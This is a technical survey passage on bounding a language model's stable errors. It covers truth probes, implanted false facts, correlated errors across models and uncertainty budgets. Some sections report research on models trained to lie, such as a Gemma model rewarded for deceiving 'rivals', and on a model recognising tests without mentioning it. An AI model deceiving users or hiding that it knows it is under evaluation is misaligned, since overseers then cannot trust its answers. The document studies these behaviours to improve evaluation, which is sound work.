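1. A truth probe detects whether a model represents a statement as true.
2. When a model stably gives a wrong answer with no incentive to do so, it usually represents that answer as true.
3. Therefore the probe will usually classify the wrong answer as true.

If this is right, a probe can reveal when a model's output differs from what it represents, for example because someone has told it to lie, but not when what it represents is false. If a model represents aluminium as the lightest structural metal and consistently says so, the probe would show no discrepancy, even though magnesium is lighter.

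Tan and colleagues found that probes carry some signal on repeated errors, but the signal was weaker than on other errors and depended on an answer key.

An example from Levinstein and Herrmann suggests how this can happen even if the model represents its wrong answers as true. An investor has an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. The investor can forecast prices well from the tips alone by assuming the opposite of each one, but these forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs. Similarly, a supervised probe may learn which patterns of activity tend to accompany mistakes, such as those typical of obscure topics. Such a probe predicts errors instead of detecting beliefs, so premise 1 is false for it. But it needs labelled mistakes to learn from, just as the investor needs a record of how past tips turned out.

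### Implanting an error on purpose

Testing the argument directly requires a model with a constant error whose content is known. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) created such models in *Believe It or Not* by training Llama 3.3 70B on false facts. For each one, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that presupposed the fact, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, so b, in the notation used earlier, is 100 °F.

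They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in four groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Events before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

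Questioning the models mostly failed to expose the errors. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and asked them to answer from first principles, but this lowered the rate of false answers only slightly. When asked to find the mistake in a text that contained an implanted fact, the models usually missed it unless the fact was among the least plausible. In four-turn debates, another model pointed out contradictions, and the trained models often defended the implanted facts with details from the made-up documents.

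Up to 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning also made almost no difference in a test of six facts implanted in Qwen3-32B, a model built for reasoning. In one case the model wrote that 350 °F was the common advice but still answered 450 °F.

Slocum and colleagues then trained an ordinary truth probe on general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted facts. They counted an implantation as successful if the probe classified the false statement as true and the correct one as false. Most facts outside the egregious group met this criterion. The probe had worked well on other sets of simple statements, so testing it on those sets did not reveal that it would misclassify both versions of these facts.

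Slocum and colleagues had more success with a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all the invented events set after the end of the training data and three of the five set before it.

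This isn't strong evidence that probes can find natural errors. The training labels marked the other implanted falsehoods as false, so the probes had examples of the kind of error they were meant to detect. They may also have relied on a trace of the implanting method, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. A mistake learned from ordinary blogs would lack that trace. On the other hand, few natural errors are supported by 40,000 mutually consistent documents, so they may be shallower. Even an implanted belief can be uneven. In the gravity example, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

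### False facts in the prompt

An error can also enter through the prompt. Slocum and colleagues wrote persuasive prompts for each of their false facts, and the ordinary truth probe classified most of those facts as true as well. But the prompted models often abandoned claims under pressure that the trained models defended. So even when the probe classifies a claim as true, that doesn't show how firmly the model will hold to it.

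In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about up to 10,000 facts, with the relevant fact placed before each document, and then tested it on facts it had never seen. Their "belief rate" is the share of answers in which the model acts on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

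Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's activations with the Jacobian lens, since a model could learn to act this way without accepting the fact. The lens translates activity in the middle layers into the words it points towards, and they counted words like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". A false fact in the prompt raised the count well above its usual level in the original model, but in the trained model it produced no more of these words than a true fact did.

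The original model's result is encouraging because an internal readout may reveal when a model is repeating a mistake from its deployment prompt that it represents as false. The trained model's result supports the central argument, since the readout stopped flagging the error once the model treated it as knowledge. But the trained model's answers were less stable than those of models trained on a single fact, and it retracted them more often when a user pushed back.

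Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for using the facts without citing the prompt. This raised the belief rate further on some tests but made the rate harder to trust, because they had trained the model on nearly the same measure meant to test its beliefs.

### Do probes measure belief?

Premise 1 has so far been assumed, but a probe may detect something that only correlates with truth in its training set. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this with negated sentences. Probes that had scored 82% on scientific facts got only 37% of negated facts right, which is worse than guessing. Training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 57%.

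A probe could have learned a property other than truth, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks". More varied training statements can rule out some of these properties. But the researcher has to label every statement correctly, which excludes disputed and unanswered questions, where a probe would be most useful.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can be badly misleading when its training data don't separate the truth from the model's answer. A prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and instructs it to tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the model's upcoming answer are the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish them.

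Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 when used to detect the truth in conversations with rivals. The prescribed answer to a rival is always the opposite of the truth, so the same probe detected that answer with an AUROC of 0.994. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation detected the true value perfectly, but it had twice as many examples, which may have helped, and it may have detected only a copy of the value in the prompt.

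In a variation, another Gemma 2 9B that had only instructions to deceive had to work out the value by comparing two numbers. The true value was still readable, but only in deeper layers. So copying alone doesn't explain the result, although this model lied less consistently.

A model may not use the information a probe reads from its activations, even if the probe is perfectly accurate. When Jayabahu pushed the reward-trained Gemma's activations in the direction the better probe had found, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

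Probes for stable errors have the same ambiguity as the ally-trained probe. On questions that a model answers correctly, "this is true" and "the model represents this as true" have identical labels. A probe trained only on such questions could be detecting either, and a perfect test score on more of them wouldn't show which. The labels differ only on questions the model gets wrong, so an evaluator needs a set of known stable errors to find out which one the probe detects.

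### Role-play and the beliefs of past eras

Role-play can make a model say something other than its default answer, even when the default answer is correct. Von Klinski and colleagues had three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, most existing probes distinguished the characters' false claims from the model's ordinary answers, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But all the false claims followed a character prompt and all the true ones followed a neutral prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used.

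To prevent this, they put both kinds of answer after the character's prompt. The score of one probe, which examines the model's activations as it answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33. Several probes seemed to track obedience. In one test, the model was told to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probes compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. Nearly every earlier probe ranked the wrong answers as more truthful.

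Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples that included instructions to give the wrong answer, so that obeying and telling the truth required different answers. It scored 0.98 even when both answers came after the character's prompt, and 1.00 on the obedience test. This is progress in detecting lies, but it doesn't show that the probe can find mistaken beliefs, because the study excluded every question that a model got wrong by default. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all the tests for known confounders, but only 0.17 on the role-play answers.

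*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses probes to score claims that people once accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light. On its scale, ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of a historical character raised the score of that era's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. The model defended those beliefs just 14% of the time when someone questioned them.

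The small increase suggests the model was mostly acting. But it also implies that these claims scored about 0.38 before any role-play, much higher than ordinary falsehoods. The probe may respond partly to how plausible a claim sounds or how often it appears in old texts. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

More intensive character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model then defended the era's false beliefs 62% of the time. Training on harmful medical advice, which made the model broadly misaligned, raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false claims tested. The size of a probe's shift is therefore a poor guide to how firmly a model will defend a claim. Probe scores were also only weakly related to whether the models defended individual statements.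 In the lightly trained models, the defence rate rose from about 7% for statements one standard deviation below the average probe score to 27% for those one standard deviation above it.

### The tools at the end of 2026

Truth probes reduce a model's activations to one number, while newer tools turn them into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes activations in words, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activations from the description. A better reconstruction requires a more informative description, but the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand.

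Anthropic used this method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. Finding such cases helps in estimating error because a model that recognises a test may answer differently than it would in ordinary use. But if the model sincerely believes something false, a faithful description of its activations should contain the same mistake.

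In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Anthropic already monitors models with tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues had described a similar change at Google DeepMind.

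### From a probe to an error bound

A probe gives no half-width for a numerical belief. An evaluator could test a separate statement for each year in which Lake Fucino might have been drained, but a probe that detects the model's belief would favour the year the model already gives. The result might confirm that the answer is sincere, which is useful when a model has a reason to answer insincerely, but it wouldn't limit how far the year is from 1878.

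For answers that are either right or wrong, a supervised probe can lower the estimated chance of error somewhat. Take 1,000 stable answers, of which 100 are wrong, and set the probe's threshold so that it flags 5% of the right ones. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, the share of wrong answers that it flags is

Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The results for four AUROCs, the first three taken from Tan and colleagues' probes for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, are:

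| AUROC | Wrong answers flagged | Error rate among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 (errors that vary between samples) | 63 of 100 | 4.1% |
| 0.79 (stable errors) | 31 of 100 | 7.5% |
| 0.73 (stable errors, probe trained on trivia) | 22 of 100 | 8.4% |
| 0.50 (guessing) | 5 of 100 | 10.0% |

An evaluator who measured the probe's performance on errors that vary between samples would estimate an error rate of about 4% for the unflagged answers, when the real rate is 7.5% or more. The AUROC has to be measured on labelled stable errors from similar questions. Without those, the safe choice is the last row of the table, which leaves the error rate at 10%.

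Flags are more useful for deciding which answers to check. At an AUROC of 0.79, the probe flags 76 answers, of which 31 are wrong. Experts who check only the flagged answers will find nearly a third of the errors but miss the 69 among the other 924 answers.

A probe can also replace the judge in prediction-powered inference, where a random sample of expert labels corrects the probe's bias. The bound stays valid even if the probe is poor, but a poor probe doesn't narrow it much. In this example, the correlation between flags and errors is only about 0.29, so even with unlimited probe scores, 400 expert labels would give only as much precision as about 440 without the probe.

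## Comparing the answers of different models

Laboratories often check their instruments by measuring the same object and comparing the results. Suppose five laboratories weigh the same steel block, and four get 500.0 g while the fifth gets 500.4 g. The fifth probably has a bias that its own repeated weighings could not have revealed. But if all five calibrated their scales with copies of one reference weight, and that reference was 0.3 g off, then all five results contain the same 0.3 g error, and comparing them won't show it.

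To see why, split the constant error of laboratory i into a part c that all the laboratories share and a part d_i of its own. Leaving out random error, its result is

y_i = θ + c + d_i

and the difference between two results is y_i − y_j = d_i − d_j. The true value and the shared error both cancel, just as the constant error cancelled when a single model repeated its answer. A comparison between language models therefore exposes a bias only if the other models don't have it too.

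Disagreement between models gives a lower limit on their error, even without an answer key. If one model dates an event to 1870 and another to 1878, at least one of them is off by four years or more. Suppose two models disagree on 12% of a set of questions that each have one correct answer. At least one model is wrong each time they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least 12%, and the worse model has an error rate of at least 6%. Agreement gives no such limit, because the models could both be right or both be making the same mistake.

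### How often two models accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it false agreement when two models both accept the same false claim. Its frequency depends on only three numbers. Take a set of false claims, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares that the two models wrongly accept. Let E₁ be 1 when the first model accepts a claim and 0 when it doesn't, and define E₂ in the same way for the second. The rate of false agreement, FA, is the average of E₁E₂. By definition, the covariance of E₁ and E₂ is

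Cov(E₁, E₂) = FA − p₁p₂

and their correlation ρ is this covariance divided by both standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Solving for FA gives

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected if the models' errors were independent. The second is the extra overlap that occurs because the models have difficulty with the same claims or have learned the same mistakes.

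With error rates of 10% and 5%, the standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.218, so FA = 0.005 + 0.065ρ:

| Correlation ρ | False agreement | Share of the better model's errors that disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 0% |

False agreement can't exceed 5%, because the two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is. At that ceiling, the other model repeats every mistake the better one makes, so it is useless as a check. An evaluator who knows both error rates but not the correlation between the errors can only narrow the rate of false agreement to a tenfold range, even after ruling out negative correlations.

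### How alike the errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the question. It covers 71 models that answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models that answered about 12,000 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, Kim, Garg and colleagues looked only at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer. On HELM, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, where picking at random among the wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

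Random picks are a weak baseline, though, because whoever writes a multiple-choice question usually makes one wrong option more tempting than the others. People who don't know the answer tend to choose it too, so some of the excess agreement comes from the design of the questions.

More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. The adjustment matters because two accurate models agree often without having anything else in common. If both are right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The basic form of the measure is

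κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

so two such models that coincided on 91% of questions would score (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account the probability that each model gives to each option. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups.

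When one model grades another and both make the same mistake, the grader will mark the mistake as correct. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5 7B's answers to be right, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model did better, getting 51% right to Qwen2.5 7B's 41%.

Errors in the answer key can make accurate models look more alike than they are. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong in the same way, and such cases make up a larger share of apparent errors as models improve. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and the paper traces at least some of this agreement to flaws in the test. Yue and Vance's 63 wrong MMLU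 keys, on which 12 models had agreed against the key, are further evidence of this effect.

Tan and colleagues found that models seldom shared their self-consistent errors. This does not necessarily contradict the results above, because their test for a shared error was very strict and their questions were open-ended, which left many more ways to be wrong. The evidence on newer models is thinner. In an exploratory check, Ding found that GPT models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than each model's general preferences among the options would explain.

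### When the majority is worse than its best member

If errors were independent, a majority vote among many decent models would almost always be right. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* with 15 models and 305 four-option questions that legal experts had reviewed. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote often went against it. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

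Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which seems too strong. The 15 models on the panel were right about 75% of the time on average, and the vote was more accurate than 11 of them. Someone who doesn't know which model is best would do better with the vote than with a model chosen at random. But finding out which model is best requires questions with known answers, and anyone who has those can estimate the error rate directly.

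### The effective number of models

One can express the loss from correlated errors as a number of independent models. Suppose n models have errors with the same variance σ², and each pair of them has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

Var = (σ²/n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which is the GUM's covariance formula applied to an average. With m independent models, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

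m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, a thousand models are worth slightly less than two independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculated the effective number of independent votes for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer to each of 1,000 items. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the effective number was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise it above about 2.6.

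The nine models' vote was right on 72.0% of the items, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). Kohli estimates that independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Standard refinements, such as weighting each model's vote by its accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap in any of four datasets.

Kohli's results for unanimous answers are the most relevant to stable beliefs. All nine models agreed on 319 items, and their shared answer was wrong on 9.1% of these, whereas independent errors would give about 0.02%. Changing the prompt or the temperature barely affected the correlation. Asking the models to reason first raised it from 0.39 to 0.46, which fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike.

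Some of Kohli's items are ambiguous, and on those the majority of annotators isn't necessarily right. Ambiguity probably isn't the main reason the effective number is low, because it was still only 2.7 on the items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Kohli also reports effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8 for panels of people. That comparison favours people, because the annotators' own majority defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them make isn't counted as a mistake.

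Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges of which of two responses is better. These are their results on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a collection of such comparisons:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
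| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest models come from three different companies but were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong at once 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Mixing strong and weak models raised the effective number of independent judges to 3.8, but the mixed panel's vote was slightly less accurate. So the effective number shouldn't be the only criterion for choosing a panel.

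The correlation of 0.56 may also be too high because of wrong labels in the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark's label is wrong for 5% of the pairs, and each judge makes independent mistakes on 3.3% of them. Each judge will then appear to be wrong 8% of the time, as these three did, and the apparent correlation between any two will be 0.56. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation, but they tested this with the small models, whose real mistakes outnumber the apparent mistakes caused by wrong labels. The three strong models had a similar correlation (0.60) on a second dataset, where their accuracy was only 71%, so wrong labels may not fully explain the correlation.

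### The case for consensus

Asking a second model can still help. The alternative is often to ask the same model again, and *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) presents good evidence that this is worse. Across five sets of questions, the average error correlation was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between models of different families. By the formula above, 32 samples from one model are equivalent to about 1.45 independent answers, while one answer each from four models of different families is equivalent to about 1.66.

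Liu's main panel consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the panel's most common answer was right 70% of the time, compared with 43% for the most common of 32 answers from Qwen3-235B alone. In another test, Qwen wrote 12 solutions to each problem. On 674 olympiad problems, choosing the solution that most of the panel agreed with gave 72.6% accuracy, while choosing Qwen's most frequent answer gave 65.4%. On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, the gain was only 2.6 points, which could easily be chance.

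Part of the advantage comes from adding better models rather than different ones. When Liu compared panels whose members had the same average accuracy, mixing models still gained 12 to 17 points on the 2024 competition, but almost nothing on the 2025 competition or on GPQA. Liu acknowledges that when the members of a panel differ a lot in strength, the vote doesn't beat its strongest member, as in the test on Colombian law.

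### The floor of shared error

Even a diverse panel sometimes agrees on a wrong answer. Liu calls the rate at which this happens the shared-error floor, because no method based on agreement can reduce the error below it. Liu derives it as follows:

1. Each question has its own difficulty, so the chance p that a model answers correctly varies between questions. Its average is the models' mean accuracy, a.
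2. The chance p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with its spread set so that the models' errors have correlation ρ.
3. A model that is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer with probability s, and some other wrong answer otherwise.
4. For M models to agree on a wrong answer, all of them must be wrong and all must choose the popular wrong answer.

This gives

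Floor = s^M · Π [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j), for j = 0 to M − 1, where k = 1/ρ − 1

Suppose four models are each right 90% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.5. Then k = 1, and the chance that all four are wrong is (0.1/1)(1.1/2)(2.1/3)(3.1/4), or 3.0%. If their errors were independent, it would be 0.01%. If there is only one plausible wrong answer (s = 1), the floor is 3.0%. If only half of wrong answers are the popular one (s = 0.5), the floor is 0.2%. With eight models, the chance that all are wrong falls only from 3.0% to 1.6%.

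The measured floors are mostly consistent with this. All four models gave the same wrong answer to none of the 60 AIME problems, 0.4% of the problems in a broader mathematics set, 3.0% of the GPQA questions and 14.3% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Wrong answers coincide more often on MMLU-Pro because each question has only ten options, whereas mathematics problems have a huge number of possible wrong answers. The olympiad problems are an exception, with a floor of 4.0%. The AIME result is also uncertain, since by the rule of three, finding no shared errors in 60 problems is compatible with a rate of up to 5%.

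Someone deciding whether to trust a unanimous answer needs the error rate among unanimous answers, whereas the floor is a share of all questions. The panel was unanimous on only about 26 of the 198 GPQA questions, and six of those 26 answers (23%) were marked wrong. The error rate among unanimous answers was 30% on MMLU-Pro and 0.5% on the broader mathematics set.

Liu examined the six GPQA cases and found that in two, the answers were correct but the grading software had failed to recognise them. In a third, all four models gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave the same quantity per gram, which is arguably not an error in the models' beliefs either. But the models clearly shared a mistake in one of the others, which asked how many revolutions a particle makes in an accelerator. All four made the same modelling assumption and answered 2,500, while the answer in the key was 3,536.

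Running such a panel doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but predicting its floor does, because calculating a, ρ and s requires knowing which answers are wrong. Liu estimates that a few hundred labelled questions from the relevant field are enough.

### Contradictions that two models share

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without any labels. It extends an older idea, that a model which contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere, to two models at once:

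1. Write each claim together with its complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. One of their examples pairs the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 with the claim that it is larger.
2. Ask each model about each claim separately.
3. Find the pairs where a model accepts both claims. It must be wrong about one of them, and nobody needs to know which.
4. Count the pairs where both models accept both claims. In each of these, both models have accepted the same false claim.
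5. Divide by the total number of pairs. The result is the consistency floor.

The method misses errors that don't lead to a contradiction. A model can accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. Someone who doesn't know which claim is true can't tell a flip from a correct answer. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In 6 of those, both also accept the true claim, and in the other 4, at least one model has flipped. The rate of false agreement is then 10%, but the consistency floor is 6%.

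Stable wrong beliefs are usually flips. For example, a model that consistently believes aluminium is the lightest structural metal will accept "aluminium is lighter than magnesium" and reject "magnesium is lighter than aluminium". If a second model does the same, their answers add nothing to the consistency floor.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Many of them answered yes too often, which makes contradictions more common, so the main comparison used a stricter threshold for counting an answer as a yes. In the three harder datasets (questions about a passage, inferences from one text to another, and the sentiment of film reviews), 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false. The consistency floor, a lower bound on this percentage computed without labels, was 2% to 11%. For simple statements about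 cities, numbers and translations, less than 3% of the agreed claims were false.

These rates probably overstate the problem for models in ordinary use, because the models answered with a single word and no reasoning. The gap between the two ranges matters more. With the stricter threshold, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. For one type of probe trained on both claims of each pair, it accounted for only 5% in the passage questions, where 73% of the shared errors were flips by both. Training a model to be consistent can therefore lower the floor without making it more accurate, so a floor near zero isn't evidence that shared errors are rare.

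The guarantee also requires the two statements in each pair to be contradictory. "Critics praised the film" and "critics attacked the film" can both be true, so two models that accept both may be right. In the tests, the complements came from the structure of the datasets, but a user would have to write new ones for each application.

### Does it help to pair different families?

Choosing the second model from a different family made little difference to false agreement when Gorbett and colleagues tested it with probes that read each model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the error correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, so the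 choice of models mattered much more than the choice of family.

According to the formula for false agreement, if both error rates are 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. In the experiment, using probes to read a model's activity instead of using its answers reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. This was almost entirely because the probes were more accurate than the answers, and their errors were at least as correlated.

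Other studies also suggest that coming from different developers is weak evidence that models are independent. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each paired models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Measuring the correlation on labelled questions is safer than inferring it from who built the models.

### An upper limit needs labels

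A safety margin has to be at least as large as the error, so setting one requires an upper limit on shared error. The consistency floor is only a lower limit. If it is 6%, the true rate of false agreement could be 6% or 60%, so a 6% margin may be far too small.

Gorbett and colleagues prove that the only upper limit on the rate of shared flips available without labels is the rate at which the two models accept the same claim. For the models' answers, that was typically 71 to 94% of pairs, so the limit is valid but too high to be useful. As with a single model, no tighter limit is possible without labels because swapping which claim in a pair is true turns a shared correct answer into a shared flip without changing any observation.

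When labels are available, the simplest upper limit on false agreement is the error rate of the better model. If a labelled sample shows that one model accepts at most 5% of false claims, then false agreement is at most 5%, however correlated the models' errors are. But the second model does not lower this limit. To get a limit that takes the agreement into account, an evaluator should label a random sample of the questions on which the models agree and apply the limits given earlier for random samples. In Liu's test on GPQA, 6 of only 26 unanimous answers were wrong, so the error rate among agreed answers could be as high as about 40%.

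Numerical answers need the same care. Suppose the archive with the undated letters asks five models for each date and takes the average. After correction for average bias, each model's errors have a standard deviation of 6 years, and the correlation between any two models is 0.5. On a typical letter, the five answers will have a standard deviation of 6 × √(1 − 0.5), or 4.2 years. Someone who treats the models as independent will divide this by √5 and report a standard uncertainty of 1.9 years. The correct figure is

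u = 6 × √((1 + 4 × 0.5)/5) = 4.6 years

so the half-width for k = 2 is 9.3 years instead of 3.8. Adding more models could never bring u below 4.2 years. The archive can't find the correlation of 0.5 by comparing the models with each other, because it depends on errors that they share. It has to estimate it from letters that historians have already dated.

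## Combining the evidence into one bound: two worked examples

No single kind of evidence covers every way a belief can be wrong, so an evaluator usually has to combine several. The method depends on whether the belief is a number or a yes-or-no answer. The two examples below, one of each kind, are invented.

### A boiling point

A chemist asks a model for the boiling point of a solvent. Sixteen samples have a mean of 183.5 °C and a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, so the standard error is 0.2/√16, or 0.05 °C. With no other evidence, the chemist would report 183.5 ± 0.1 °C.

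The chemist then collects three more pieces of evidence:

1. Nine related compounds have published measurements. The model's values for them are 1.5 °C too high on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, so the standard error of the average is 1.5/√9 = 0.5 °C.
2. A provenance check suggests that the model learned all nine values from one old handbook. The solvent isn't in that handbook. Judging by similar tables, a value from another source could have an offset up to 1.0 °C higher or lower, which gives a standard uncertainty of 1.0/√3 = 0.58 °C.
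3. The chemist tested the nine compounds with one fixed question but asked about the solvent in different words. An audit shows that rewording moves the model's answers by up to 0.6 °C either way, so u is 0.6/√3 = 0.35 °C.

All sixteen samples used the same wording, so their scatter doesn't already include its effect, and the third component isn't counted twice. Subtracting the average offset gives 182.0 °C, with this uncertainty budget:

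| Source of uncertainty | Basis | u (°C) | Share of the variance | Total u without it (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between samples | 16 answers | 0.05 | 0.4% | 0.84 |
| Correction of −1.5 °C | 9 reference compounds | 0.50 | 35% | 0.68 |
| Value from another source | judged limits of ±1.0 °C | 0.58 | 47% | 0.61 |
| Wording | audit, limits of ±0.6 °C | 0.35 | 17% | 0.77 |
| Total | root sum of squares | 0.84 | 100% | |

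With a coverage factor of 2, the result is 182.0 ± 1.7 °C, an interval 17 times as wide as the one from resampling alone. If the chemist's software can't apply the correction, the rule that Phillips and colleagues proposed gives 183.5 °C with limits of +0.2 and −3.2 °C.

The chemist should work on the third line first. JCGM recommend getting more data when a component known only by its limits contributes a lot to the total. Halving those limits would reduce the total from 0.84 to 0.68 °C. Testing 36 reference compounds instead of nine would reduce it to 0.72 °C, and taking 64 samples instead of 16 would make no visible difference. A chemist with a flask and a thermometer could measure the boiling point directly, so budgets like this are mainly useful where a direct measurement is expensive or impossible.

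The 0.5 °C in the second line is the uncertainty of the average offset, and it applies to the solvent only if the model is off by the same amount for every compound. That is plausible if the published measurements are uncertain by about 1.5 °C each, which would explain the scatter in the differences. If the measurements are accurate to 0.1 °C, the scatter must come from the model, and the solvent's offset could easily be 1.5 °C away from the average. Adding a line for this scatter would raise the total to 1.72 °C and the interval to ±3.4 °C.

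The last two components may also be related. If one cause pushes both errors in the same direction, their uncertainties add directly, giving a total of 1.05 °C and an interval of ±2.1 °C. But rewording may change the answer only because it makes the model recall a different table. In that case the ±1.0 °C already includes the ±0.6 °C, and the chemist should delete the wording line, which leaves a total of 0.77 °C. Checking whether the reworded answers match another published table would help distinguish these cases.

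### Medicines that interact

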